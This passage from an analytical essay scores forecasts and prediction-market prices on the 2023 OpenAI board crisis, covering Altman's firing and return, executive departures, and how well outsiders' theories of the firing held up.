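| Sutskever leaves or has a diminished role by year-end | 90% | He left in May | 0.01 |
| Murati leaves or has a diminished role by year-end | 75% | She left in September | 0.06 |
| OpenAI does not release the full investigation report | 85% | It published only a summary | 0.02 |
| Microsoft's observer seat on the board becomes a voting seat | 25% | Microsoft gave up the seat in July | 0.06 |
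| Serious work on Altman's chip-factory plans continues | 75% | Too vague to score | – |

(The Microsoft news appears in an update to Manifold's *Will OpenAI have another public board issue before 2025?*) His six scored forecasts have an average score of about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. All six questions resolved the way he thought more likely.

This is a good record, but the six results in the table count for much less than six separate successes, though for more than one. Nearly all of them follow from a single judgement, stated in Branwen's title, that Altman had won. If Altman had won, he would probably keep his job, regain his board seat and outlast the people who had complained about him, and a damaging report would probably stay private.

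The forecast about Murati was better than the one about Sutskever because her departure was harder to predict. The Sutskever forecast would have come true even if he had stayed in a lesser job, and in March he was already off the board and Altman could not describe his status. Murati was still chief technology officer and had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Branwen relied on that day's *New York Times* story, which reported that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board, and on a note she sent to staff, which he thought sounded desperate. An AI researcher bet him $1,000 that he was wrong. When she resigned, Branwen observed that many people at OpenAI seemed surprised. Altman said she had told him only that morning.

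He relied partly on private information. In the same post, he mentions having been told that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality. Well-connected commentators often hear such details, but this makes his success slightly weaker evidence of what an ordinary reader could have predicted.

A naive forecast of Sutskever's departure would start from how often OpenAI's founders left. Fortune (2024) counted only three of the eleven original founders still there in September 2024, after Murati's exit. Spread evenly since the company's start, that is a loss of about 14% a year, which would give any one founder about a 12% chance of leaving between March and December 2024. Sutskever had recently voted to fire the CEO, so the baseline for him was far higher, though nobody has good statistics on executives who lose a boardroom fight and stay on. I guess that most people asked in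 March would have put his chance of leaving above 50%, and that Branwen's main advantage was his willingness to say 90%.

His misses are mostly outside the numbered list. He expected the interim directors to finish their work and hand over to a new board, but D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers all stayed on for the time being, which he acknowledged as a surprise the next day. He wondered whether Brockman might get his board seat back, but Brockman was on leave by September. The list also omits John Schulman, another co-founder, who had moved to Anthropic by August, and Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, two senior researchers who resigned on the same day as Murati. He correctly picked out the two people most exposed by the crisis, but he did not forecast how many other senior people would leave OpenAI.

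Specific names were generally hard to predict, even when forecasters could work out what the winner of the power struggle would want to do next. Seventy-three people traded in Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board of directors*, but none of the three outside directors whom OpenAI appointed in March 2024 had been a serious prospect there. One trader complained that the market had been "particularly bad" at this, and another replied that the list of possible candidates was practically endless. Branwen had predicted outsiders who would make the board look diverse and independent, but named no one.

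### Betting on the next exit

Since the crisis, traders have rarely been without a contract on Altman's departure. Polymarket had one covering 25 September 2024, the day Murati resigned, to the end of that year. It drew 1,065 traders but only $78,000, according to Struct, and ended as a no. Another $332,000 changed hands on the next one, Accrue's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before April?* (2024). On Kalshi's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?*, volume for 2025 had reached $58,792 by April. (Kalshi's description of the market dates the firing to "Friday, November 20, 2023", which was a Monday, and the day Kalshi opened its first contract on the subject.)

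Only play-money markets offer longer-range prices, and these are hard to take literally. One set of Manifold markets gave Altman an 80% chance of still being in charge at the end of 2026 and 69% at the end of 2027. That implies a 14% chance of leaving during 2027, close to the ordinary turnover of chief executives. But a market listed beside Manifold's *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* gave him only a 40% chance of still being in charge in the middle of 2028. The figures are consistent only if he had a better than 40% chance of leaving in the first half of 2028. More likely, too few people cared enough to bring the prices into line.

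In 2026, prices for Altman's exit by the end of the year ranged from 13% to 23%. The lowest was in March, on Manifold's *7. Sam Altman will step aside as CEO of OpenAI*, which had 19 traders and was based on a list of predictions by Rob Toews in *Forbes*. Toews argued that Google was overtaking OpenAI, that Altman had taken on too many ventures, and that a company preparing to go public would want a more conventional leader, as Uber had when it replaced its founder. He named Fidji Simo, who already ran OpenAI's applications business, as the likely successor. He also thought the handover would be managed so carefully that the public would never learn whether Altman had chosen to leave or the board had forced him out. If so, the market could resolve to yes without outsiders learning what had happened inside the company.

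The highest price was on Polymarket, where Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* showed 23 cents on 11 May, in the middle of the Musk trial, up six cents in a week. With less than eight months left, that was equivalent to about a one-in-three chance over a full year, well above the usual turnover. The rise is weak evidence that the trial testimony changed traders' expectations, because one person could have caused all of it. Traders had exchanged only $11.89 in the previous 24 hours, the market had $3,300 in liquidity, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was five cents, nearly as large as the week's rise.

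Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?* showed the corresponding Kalshi contract at 16% by June. The contract's rules deal with one weakness of the old Manifold market by counting an interim chief executive as a change, so a repeat of November 2023 would pay out even if Altman returned within the week. The rules also bar trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of the organisations used to verify the result, including OpenAI. Kalshi has good legal reasons for this, but if people obey, the contract excludes the people who could have given a warning in 2023.

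The price of a contract on a chief executive's departure is a rough gauge of visible pressure. It can respond to a damaging trial, a bad year against Google or open preparations for a successor, but it can't be expected to respond to four directors talking in private. A rising price also doesn't show whether the pressure comes from a dispute over safety or from a wish for someone with more experience of running a listed company.

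The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts both expire on 31 December 2026, and the short time left now affects their prices more than anything else. If the risk of Altman's exit had stayed constant since June, a price of 16% then would have fallen to about 2% by early December. A low price this month therefore doesn't show that his position has become safer, and even a price of 6% or 7% would imply a higher daily risk than the June price did.

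## How well did prices track whether Altman would return?

After the board fired Altman, outsiders could bet on a much easier question, whether he would get his job back. Real-money traders thought a return unlikely early on Monday 20 November, about an even bet that afternoon and likely by Tuesday afternoon. OpenAI announced his return that night. Prices mostly followed the news, and at some hours they gave a very bad forecast.

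### From the firing to the announcement

Manifold's traders reacted first because users can open a market there in minutes. In the first day, they thought Altman probably would not be back within a year. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy then reported in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* that on Saturday he was discussing a return while major investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Over the weekend, traders on Manifold put his chances at about 50%.

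By late Sunday the talks had failed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline of the weekend, in another post titled *OpenAI*, Bloomberg reported at 11:16 p.m. (all times are Eastern) that Murati aimed to rehire Altman while the board looked for someone else. The board chose Shear. The news was hard to follow even for people reading all of it. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) has a photo caption that still describes Murati as planning to bring Altman back.

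On Polymarket, the contract on Altman's return by the end of the year fell to 10 cents after Bloomberg reported the appointment, according to CoinDesk. CoinDesk published that price at 7:44 a.m. on Monday but gave no time zone. The time was probably UTC, or 2:44 a.m. Eastern, because CoinDesk used UTC for updates to a later story and this story mentions neither of Monday's two big developments.

The first came at 2:53 a.m., when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2023) wrote later that day that the saga had "seemed to wrap" around then. At 8:15 a.m. Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. The second was the staff letter, which had 505 signatures when it came out and about 650 soon afterwards.

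CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* reports that the price then fell as low as 18 cents by midday, recovered to 50, and stayed between 48 and 53 for the afternoon. It rose to 55 late in the American day, when Bloomberg reported intensive negotiations.

Kalshi's market opened at 4:45 p.m. on Monday. Kalshi reported that its contract on Altman traded near 60 cents that evening and the next morning. The price went as high as 88 cents on Tuesday afternoon and was 76 at the last close before the announcement. Gutierrez and O’Malley's newsletter *Betting on Sam Altman*, written before anyone knew the outcome, gives similar figures of 59% on Tuesday morning and 78% late that afternoon.

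The table sets these prices beside the latest news and gives the Brier score that each one earned (lower is better).

| Time (Eastern) | Latest news | Price of a return | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend of 18–19 November | Altman is discussing a return | Manifold, about 50% | 0.25 |
| Monday, about 2:45 a.m. | The board has appointed Shear | Polymarket, 10% | 0.81 |
| Monday, by midday | Microsoft has hired Altman; staff threaten to follow him | Polymarket, low of 18% | 0.67 |
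| Monday afternoon | More staff sign the letter | Polymarket, 48–53% | 0.27–0.22 |
| Monday evening to Tuesday morning | Bloomberg reports intensive talks | Kalshi, about 60% | 0.16 |
| Tuesday, about 2:30 a.m. | The same | Polymarket, 55% | 0.20 |
| Tuesday afternoon, peak | Nearly all staff threaten to leave | Kalshi, 88% | 0.01 |
| Tuesday, last close | No deal announced yet | Kalshi, 76% | 0.06 |

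### Did prices lead the reporting?

There is little sign that prices moved ahead of the news. Polymarket's fall on Sunday night and its late rise on Monday each followed a Bloomberg report. The recovery in between followed a public letter and a post in which Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, changed sides. If anything, traders may have been slow to react on Monday morning, when the price of a bet on Altman's return fell as low as 18 cents. CoinDesk doesn't give the exact time of that low, so it may have come before Sutskever's post.

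Tuesday's rise is the best candidate for a price move that came before the news. Kalshi's contract gained almost 30 cents between the morning and the afternoon peak, hours before OpenAI announced anything. But journalists were already covering the talks, and the price then dropped 12 cents as the deal approached, when a trader with good information about the negotiations would have been buying.

Prices could still be useful to someone who wasn't following every report. On Manifold's market about whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024, one trader who hadn't yet seen the news asked why the price was so high and whether there were reports of Altman returning. Prices can only help in this way if other traders have read the reports.

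### Why the hour matters so much

The working for three of the scores is short:

$$(0.10-1)^2=0.81,\qquad (0.55-1)^2\approx 0.20,\qquad (0.76-1)^2\approx 0.06$$

The first two figures come from the same Polymarket contract, about a day apart. The price before dawn on Monday was a far worse forecast than a coin flip, and a day later it was slightly better than one. Critics of prediction markets and people who sell access to them can both quote accurate prices that support their view, such as the first figure for the critics and a Kalshi price from Tuesday for the sellers.

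The two exchanges can be compared fairly only for hours when both were open. The one good overlap is the night from Monday to Tuesday, when Polymarket stood at 55% and Kalshi at about 60%, for scores of 0.20 and 0.16. That gap doesn't show that Kalshi's traders were better, because differences between the two contracts could easily have produced it. Under the rules reproduced by Struct, Polymarket's contract paid out if Altman resumed the job by 31 December 2023. Kalshi's paid out if OpenAI announced him as its next permanent chief executive by 31 December 2024, so he had an extra year. But a rival who got the permanent job first would probably have ended his chances on Kalshi.

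Averaging over several moments is fairer than choosing one, but only if nobody picked the moments for being dramatic. Polymarket's reported prices of 10, 18, 50 and 55 cents have an average Brier score of 0.48, nearly twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. That average is too harsh because two of the four prices are low points that a journalist thought worth mentioning. A better average would weight each price by how long it lasted. This could be calculated from Polymarket's trades, which are on a public blockchain, but press reports include too few prices to do it.

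The final figures are even less useful. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* shows 179 forecasters and a community prediction of 99%, which would earn an almost perfect score. But without the earlier forecasts, we can't tell how many of those people were confident before the announcement.

### Kalshi's "foregone conclusion"

The morning after the deal, Kalshi published an article about its traders' success. The company acknowledged that many people would see Altman's return as a stunning reversal, but said it was "already a foregone conclusion" for its traders, who had been bullish "from the start" apart from a few momentary dips.

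Kalshi's contract was certified on Monday 20 November, according to the US derivatives regulator's register, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023). By the time trading opened that afternoon, Sutskever had recanted, most of the staff had threatened to leave, and Polymarket's price had recovered to around 50 cents. Kalshi therefore has no prices from Sunday night, when the board had just hired a replacement and a return looked least likely. Polymarket's traders badly underestimated Altman's chances that night.

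Altman's return wasn't a foregone conclusion by Kalshi's own prices either. A price of 60 cents implied a 40% chance that he would not get the job, and the last close still implied a 24% chance. A fair summary would have been that his return was more likely than not, and that its odds were rising on Tuesday. Kalshi makes money when people trade, so it has a reason to prefer the stronger claim.

### Should a good price have swung like that?

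CoinDesk's description of Polymarket's traders as "bipolar" is a little unfair, because forecasts should change when the facts do, and the facts changed several times. Astral Codex Ten could later pick out on Manifold's chart the firing, the first plan to reinstate Altman, the collapse of that plan, and the second, successful plan. A forecaster who stayed at 70% throughout would have scored better on Monday morning, but would have had to ignore the appointment of a new chief executive.

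Monday's news was also hard to interpret because Microsoft's offer could push the odds of Altman's return in either direction. It gave him somewhere else to work, which made a return look less necessary. But staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI who wanted to move, which made their threat to leave believable. Traders took part of a day to settle on which effect mattered more.

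This defence has limits, though, because a well-calibrated price can't reverse itself as often as it likes. Suppose the chance of a return really was 50% over the weekend. Call $h$ the chance that the price touches 10% at some point before the question is settled. If prices are fair and move in small steps, the average of the possible outcomes has to equal the starting price:

$$0.50 = h\times 0.10+(1-h)\times 1$$

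This gives $h\approx 0.56$. If the price is fair, Altman should return one time in ten after it reaches 10%. A fair price that starts at 50% should therefore fall to 10% and still end in a return only about 5.6% of the time, or once in 18. News can make prices jump straight past 10%, which makes such a reversal slightly rarer. A result this rare suggests that 10% was too low, but it could also be chance, and people remember this crisis partly because it was so strange.

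I think a sensible forecast at 2:45 on Monday morning was a 20% or 25% chance that Altman would return. Two deadlines for the board to resign had passed, and the directors had hired an outsider, who had accepted. But the executive they had just replaced wanted Altman back, as did many of the staff, and an AI company is worth little without its researchers. The directors controlled the formal decision but had little control over what would be left of the company afterwards. A forecast of 20% or 25% would have scored 0.64 or 0.56, which is better than the market price's 0.81 but still poor. Much of the error in the price was bad luck, because nobody outside could know that Sutskever would change sides within six hours.

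### How few people were trading

A few hundred people set the prices that journalists quoted as the odds during the crisis. Traders had put over $275,000 into Polymarket's contract on Altman's return by the time OpenAI announced it, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement*. Struct gives final totals of $367,000, 225 traders and 1,710 trades. Kalshi's market on the next chief executive drew $72,692.

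Some of the later trading added almost no information about whether Altman would return. If the two Polymarket totals count money the same way, about a quarter of the volume came after the announcement. One buyer spent roughly $5,290 on shares at 99.9 cents each, for a profit of about $5 when the contract paid out. CoinDesk noted that the contract remained open after OpenAI, Altman and Nadella had all announced his return, because nobody had yet submitted a result to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's contracts. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported the formal reinstatement only on 29 November.

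A few traders also had a lot of influence on the price. The largest position CoinDesk found belonged to Xinako, who had spent about $30,000 on shares in Altman's return, at an average of 65 cents each. That was more than a tenth of all the money bet on the contract by then. The biggest holder on the other side, who traded as "Ilya Sutskever", had lost about $10,000. If either had been away that week, the price might have been several cents different for hours at a time.

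Volume can mislead far more than this. Struct shows $2 million in volume on whether Altman would sue OpenAI, from only 34 traders and 209 trades. The average is nearly $10,000 a trade, yet the recent trades it displays are worth between nothing and about $6. A few enormous trades in nearly worthless shares could explain the gap, if the site counts each share at its full one-dollar value. Whatever the explanation, the volume isn't evidence that people cared more about a lawsuit than about who would run the company.

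Even with trading this thin, prices can show large differences in traders' judgement, such as that between 10 cents on Monday morning and 78 on Tuesday afternoon. Newspaper coverage at the time fits both prices. Smaller differences are unreliable, so we can't tell whether Polymarket's 55 or Kalshi's 60 was closer to the truth.

### Bets on Altman's next company, his successor and the directors

Murati was the first favourite on Manifold to become OpenAI's next permanent chief executive, a natural guess that looked poor within two days. Kalshi still listed her on Monday, along with Shear and Kyle Vogt, who had just resigned from the self-driving car company Cruise.

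Polymarket had a contract on whether Shear would still be in charge at the end of Sunday 26 November. It had fallen as low as 32 cents during Monday's trading but was back at 68 by early Tuesday, for a Brier score of 0.46. At the same moment Altman's return stood at 55. The two prices add up to 123%, so they make sense together only if traders saw at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would return after that. In other words, at least two-fifths of Altman's chance of returning lay in the following five weeks. He had a deal within a day. Traders expected a slower crisis than they got, or else too few people were trading both contracts to keep the prices consistent. Struct counts 114 traders on the Shear contract, whose last trades priced his survival at well under a cent. (A pedant could have objected, since Altman's formal reinstatement came three days after the deadline.)

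Altman's other obvious option was to start a company. Over the weekend, Manifold traders put the chance of this at 38%. Early on Monday, Polymarket traders gave a 24% chance that he would announce one by Friday 24 November. He didn't, so their forecast scored 0.06. Struct lists 93 traders and $90,000 in volume for that market. The price on Kalshi's version never rose above 9 cents, which the exchange cited as further evidence of its traders' good judgement. But the rules of Kalshi's *Sam Altman starts new company before 2024?* (2023) explicitly exclude his Microsoft job. By the time anyone could trade, Altman had accepted Microsoft's offer and was also negotiating to get his old job back, so he had little reason to start a company before New Year.

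The contracts on the directors were even easier to predict by the time of the reported prices. Kalshi's *OpenAI board members leaving before 2024?* (2023) opened at 7:05 p.m. on Monday, but the prices in Kalshi's article are from 10 a.m. on Wednesday, and OpenAI had named the new board the night before. Traders correctly made Toner and McCauley heavy favourites to leave. They still gave Sutskever about a 20% chance of staying, although he was not on the announced list, and D'Angelo up to a 17% chance of leaving, although he was. Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo kept his seat. These prices score 0.04 and 0.03, which are good scores, but OpenAI's announcement had already largely settled the question.

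Two smaller Polymarket contracts also concerned the board. One, on whether all four directors would leave by 26 November, drew 45 traders, according to Struct, and resolved No because D'Angelo stayed. The other, on whether OpenAI would announce by the end of the month that Altman was rejoining the board, had 47 traders and $15,000 in volume. This market was thin enough for one small purchase to distort the price. Struct's trade list shows that, between trades at a tenth of a cent, somebody spent about $17 on 75 shares at 23 cents each. Just after that trade, the last price implied a 23% chance of something that everyone else trading the contract considered practically impossible.

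### The Worldcoin token

Traders could also bet on Altman through the cryptocurrency of Worldcoin, a project he had co-founded that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Weiss (2023) reported in *Worldcoin’s price seesaws as saga of former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman consumes* that the token fell from about $2.04 to $1.84 after the firing. It reached $2.54 on Sunday, while Altman was negotiating his return, and was down to $2.29 on Monday morning after Shear's appointment.

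The token moved in the expected direction each time, but the size of the moves is hard to interpret, and there is no sensible way to convert a price of $2.29 into a probability that Altman would return to OpenAI. On Monday morning, with Altman out and his return looking unlikely, the token was worth 12% more than before he was fired. Buyers may have hoped he would have more time for Worldcoin, or may have simply liked seeing him in the news. Other AI-themed tokens had also risen that weekend, which CoinDesk linked partly to an announcement by Elon Musk about his own AI company.

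## How well did outsiders work out why Altman was fired?

By early December 2023, most people who followed the crisis closely had the main reason roughly right. They believed Altman had misled the directors, most recently while trying to get Toner off the board. They had learned this mostly from leaks to journalists, and many had first spent days on explanations that later evidence doesn't support.

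The board gave the basic reason at the outset, when it said Altman had been "not consistently candid". Larks (2023) copied the board's statement onto a discussion forum within an hour of the announcement, in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. Few readers took the statement at face value. Some forum commenters called it a pretext to hide a philosophical quarrel between Altman and Sutskever. The AI critic Gary Marcus recalled in *Not consistently candid* that for a long time "nearly everyone brushed [the directors] off".

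### Why it is hard to bet on a motive

The biggest market on the question was on Manifold, with about Ṁ1.7 million at stake. It paid out on every true answer and so, as Astral Codex Ten complained, rewarded vagueness. Adding detail to a claim never makes it more likely to be true, so "he misled the board" is a safer bet than "he misled the board about Toner", which is safer than "he told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone". The last answer would therefore have been the worst investment of the three, although it was the most informative.

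Someone added the board's own phrase about candour as an answer, and the market's creator removed it. That was sensible because the market was meant to produce new information, but later evidence supports that answer better than any other.

By 4 December the betting had stabilised. One leading answer was that the public wouldn't find out why Altman was fired. The others were all versions of the same explanation, that the directors thought he was manipulating them to get rid of Toner. Readers of the chart had to notice the overlap themselves, because adding the prices of answers that can all be true at once doesn't give a meaningful total.

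Traders in the rival market, where the answers were exclusive and the payouts summed to one, also favoured the attempt to oust a director and gave little weight to the idea that OpenAI had discovered AGI. But the market's creator could split the credit between answers, so a price was not simply a probability. A price of 70 cents could mean that traders were sure an answer would get 70% of the credit, or that they saw a 70% chance of it getting all the credit and a 30% chance of it getting none.

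A fixed list of answers may also omit the true explanation if that explanation emerges after the market opens, and all the money then moves to "Other". Newspapers, for example, did not report the complaints from OpenAI's executives until December.

Published accounts of these two markets end with the early December prices and don't record how either one paid out. The payouts would be weak evidence of whether traders had worked out why Altman was fired. Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the firing, and jurors heard Toner's and McCauley's testimony in May 2026. A market creator who ruled before this testimony had to rely on the same news reports as the traders, so the ruling would mostly show whether traders had guessed which reports the creator would believe.

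One narrower market was about whether information would emerge by mid-2024 that the board had pushed Altman out over "personal, non-AI issues". Under its rules, using his influence to get someone fired would count, but keeping secrets to manipulate the board into decisions he wanted would not. The Toner episode arguably fits both descriptions. A shared Google document records that in March 2024 somebody gave the AI model Claude 3 Opus the rules, some traders' comments and an Associated Press story about the WilmerHale findings, and asked it to judge. The model favoured No, at about 80%. By then the argument was about the meaning of "personal", and knowing more about OpenAI would not have settled it.

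In Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI*, traders bet on an entire narrative from a Reddit comment, in which the directors made a reasonable tactical decision and came out as the main winners. The market stood at 26%, with 18 traders. One of them thought the theory might be right except for the part about the board getting what it wanted, and asked which way he should bet. A low probability for the whole theory is weak evidence against any single part of it, because five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true.

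People also bet on unsupported allegations about Altman's personal conduct. A market can make such a claim seem more credible than it is, because a price of 3% looks like a measured risk even when it reflects one user's small bet. CoinDesk reported that a Polymarket contract on whether he would face criminal charges by the end of November traded at 1 cent. A leaked memo had already ruled out malfeasance. Traders were right to dismiss the idea, but a contract can't trade much lower than 1 cent, however baseless the claim.

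### How the main theories held up

The table lists the theories roughly in order of how well later evidence supports them.

| Theory | Standing at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled the board | The board's own explanation, widely dismissed as a pretext | Right |
| Executives complained about him | Little known until December reporting | Right, but outsiders learned it late |
| He tried to remove Toner by deceiving other directors | One version at 23% early on; the leading answer by 4 December | Right about an important episode, too narrow as a full explanation |
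| He had undisclosed business interests | A secondary theme in the reporting | A small part of the complaint about honesty |
| The board and Altman clashed over safety and speed | The leading press theory on the first day | Mostly wrong about the motive |
| D'Angelo had a conflict of interest | Very popular on X | Unsupported |
| Researchers had made a breakthrough called Q* | Widely reported from 22 November, but doubted by traders | Wrong |

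Four days after the firing, Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) gave a good account of the loss of trust. It cited a person familiar with the board's thinking, who said that no single incident had set off the firing and that most directors increasingly doubted Altman's candour. In December, The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) similarly described months of concern about his manoeuvring and lack of openness.

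Axios's report closely matches what Toner said under oath in 2026, but Axios's source may have been a director or someone a director had briefed. If so, the two accounts aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. WilmerHale's review is the better check because its client wanted Altman to stay.

Many outsiders mistakenly looked for one lie big enough to justify the firing. Toner's testimony about the ChatGPT launch shows why they couldn't find it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she said she wasn't surprised to learn of the launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She had concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the directors oversee him. Someone who already knew about a dozen such incidents would have interpreted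 the launch very differently from someone hearing about it for the first time.

#### The attempt to remove Toner

On 21 November the *New York Times* reported that Altman had attacked Toner over her paper. Around then, Manifold traders put a 23% chance on the claim that Altman had tried to compromise the directors' independence by emailing staff about reprimanding Toner, and that this was a significant factor in the firing. If all of this had been true, the forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.59 (lower is better). But the later evidence is about what Altman told other directors, and the email is a side issue, so the forecast is best left unscored.

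One forum commenter who quoted the price reasonably asked why the directors had complained about Altman's candour if the problem was that he had threatened the board's independence. On 1 December, the *New Yorker* reported an explanation that connected the two. Some directors were aggrieved because they had compared notes and decided that Altman had lied to them by claiming that other directors supported Toner's removal. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

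Three days later, Astral Codex Ten found that traders in both markets agreed on this explanation. They were right, but they had already had the weekend to read a detailed article about the episode.

The quarrel over Toner's paper can't fully explain the firing, because the paper came out in October 2023, and by then Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least most of a year. The quarrel could explain why other directors came to agree with him, or why they moved quickly.

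#### Complaints from executives

Traders had much less information here. In the week after Astral Codex Ten's post, *Time* reported that senior OpenAI leaders had brought concerns about Altman to the board, and the *Washington Post* reported that some had described him as psychologically abusive. None of the leading answers on 4 December mentioned complaints from senior leaders.

Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who has since testified that Altman was "creating chaos", as Khaleej Times reported. Outsiders who relied on the markets at the start of December would have thought the question was settled while much of the evidence was still missing.

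#### Safety against speed

*Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) described the leading theory of the first day, which was that the directors of OpenAI, a charity that had become a commercial giant, seemed to have sided with people who feared AI against a chief executive who wanted to sell it. The article had some evidence for this. A person with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to commercialise products and how to reduce harms. Current and former employees had told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products.

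These sources may well have described real disagreements, but they or their readers wrongly assumed that the disagreements had caused the firing. *What's Sam's fault, man?*, an explanatory website from that weekend, also blamed a philosophical divide, yet its summary acknowledged that most employees had been told nothing. An employee could describe the arguments in the office accurately and still be guessing about what happened in a meeting of four directors.

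Evidence against the safety theory also emerged before the weekend was over. In a leaked memo quoted by CoinDesk, management ruled out safety and security practices, malfeasance and finances as reasons for the firing. Outsiders had reason to be cautious about the memo because management had an interest in calming staff and investors, but WilmerHale later reached a similar conclusion. The safety theory still has some merit because the directors believed Altman had misinformed them about safety reviews.

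The same website did better on who was behind the firing, naming Sutskever as a possible instigator. This was a natural guess, because Brockman had already revealed that Sutskever delivered the news to Altman. Toner's testimony supports the guess. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said the process had started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns.

#### Business interests on both sides

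One popular theory on X was that D'Angelo had removed Altman to help his own company, Quora, which had a competing chatbot business. No testimony or document made public since supports this. OpenAI's decision to keep D'Angelo on the board also counts against it, because Altman's allies would have had good reason to remove a director who had acted for a rival product.

There is more evidence for suspicions about Altman's own interests. The *New York Times* reported on 9 December that directors thought he had not been forthcoming about Tigris, his plan for a chip venture. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that they had a similar complaint about his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which was worth $175 million and whose profits would not go to OpenAI's investors. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

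At the trial, Zilis also raised a concern about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. She thought it came "super out of left field", Robertson and colleagues report. But Zilis had left the board months before the firing, so her testimony is poor evidence of why the four directors voted to fire Altman. They seem to have seen the fund and the chip venture as further examples of things he hadn't told them.

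### Q*

On 22 November, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") before Altman was fired. Hetzner (2023) repeated the story the next day in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, under a headline about a threat to humanity. Q* could reportedly solve some maths problems only at the level of a schoolchild, but people were excited about what that might lead to.

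Manifold users tested the Q* story well by opening separate markets on its parts. By 4 December they thought that Q* existed, that it wasn't a breakthrough and that it had played no part in the firing. The directors' testimony supports the last of these views, and Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman since long before the reported warning. Readers also had reason to doubt the story before Reuters published it. A day earlier, Axios had noted speculation about a technical breakthrough but reported its source's view that there had been no massive recent leap.

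Traders later changed their minds about how important Q* was. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and was much better at maths. Reuters had by then linked Q* to a project called Strawberry, and many traders believed that Strawberry had become o1. A later copy of the Manifold market *Does OpenAI's Q* 'breakthrough' represent a significant advance in AI capabilities?* shows a price of 84%. That price could easily mislead someone researching the firing, because the market's creator had edited the title so that Q* no longer needed any connection with Altman's dismissal. A trader could be sure that Q* mattered and still think the Reuters theory of the crisis was wrong.

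Even Q*'s existence was hard to settle. Manifold's "Is OpenAI's Q* real?" had 140 traders and stood at 87%, but its rules required the model to be the one in the Reuters article. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI wasn't ready to talk about Q*. One trader took this as confirmation, while another thought Altman was feeding a false rumour and that the market should resolve to No.

Manifold's "Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q* Algorithm in 2024" did resolve to No. This seems inconsistent with the 87% in the other market, where traders cited o1, released in 2024, as their best evidence that Q* was real. The two markets' creators probably wanted different standards of proof. OpenAI could have settled the question for both, but it had no reason to do so for the benefit of traders.

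### The rumoured merger with Anthropic

Astral Codex Ten's post of 4 December also covered a market on a rumour that OpenAI's board had sought a merger with Anthropic. Scott Alexander wrote that traders seemed to think the directors "didn't actually try it".

Polymarket had a contract that people could easily confuse with this one. According to Struct's *Will OpenAI merge with Anthropic in 2023*, it paid out only if the companies officially announced an agreement to merge by 31 December. The contract drew 18 traders and $15,000 in volume. No announcement came, so someone who fully believed the rumour could still have made money by betting against the merger.

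The rumour started with The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. A person with direct knowledge told the outlet that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger while trying to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job, and it wasn't clear whether the merger idea had led to serious talks. TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), an agency report published on 21 November, gave the same account.

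Sutskever's deposition confirmed the core of The Information's story two years later. There was a proposal, and the directors discussed it on a call with Anthropic's leaders. If that counts as trying, the Manifold traders were wrong. If the market's creator had required a formal offer or a board vote, the traders could have been right on a technicality, because the talks ended so quickly. Either way, The Information's report was a better guide than the market to what had happened that weekend.

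Who approached whom is still unclear, and Sutskever's is no longer the only account of what the directors wanted. After OpenAI's critics began examining his deposition, Toner wrote that she had not set up the call and disagreed with his memory of the other directors supporting a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She was somewhat more favourable to the idea in her trial testimony, where AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes her as calling Amodei's possible appointment "an option worth considering". Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* adds that OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. Both are second-hand summaries, but they make the directors' interest easier to understand, since the board faced losing the people who ran the company.

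Alexander had guessed at something like this. He wrote that if he had been running OpenAI and all his employees were about to leave, he might have tried a merger in the hope of improving AI safety somewhat. (People who worry about AI risk generally want fewer companies competing at the frontier.) His guess about the circumstances was good, and he could reasonably have given it a little more weight relative to the market price.

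### What the commentators worked out for themselves

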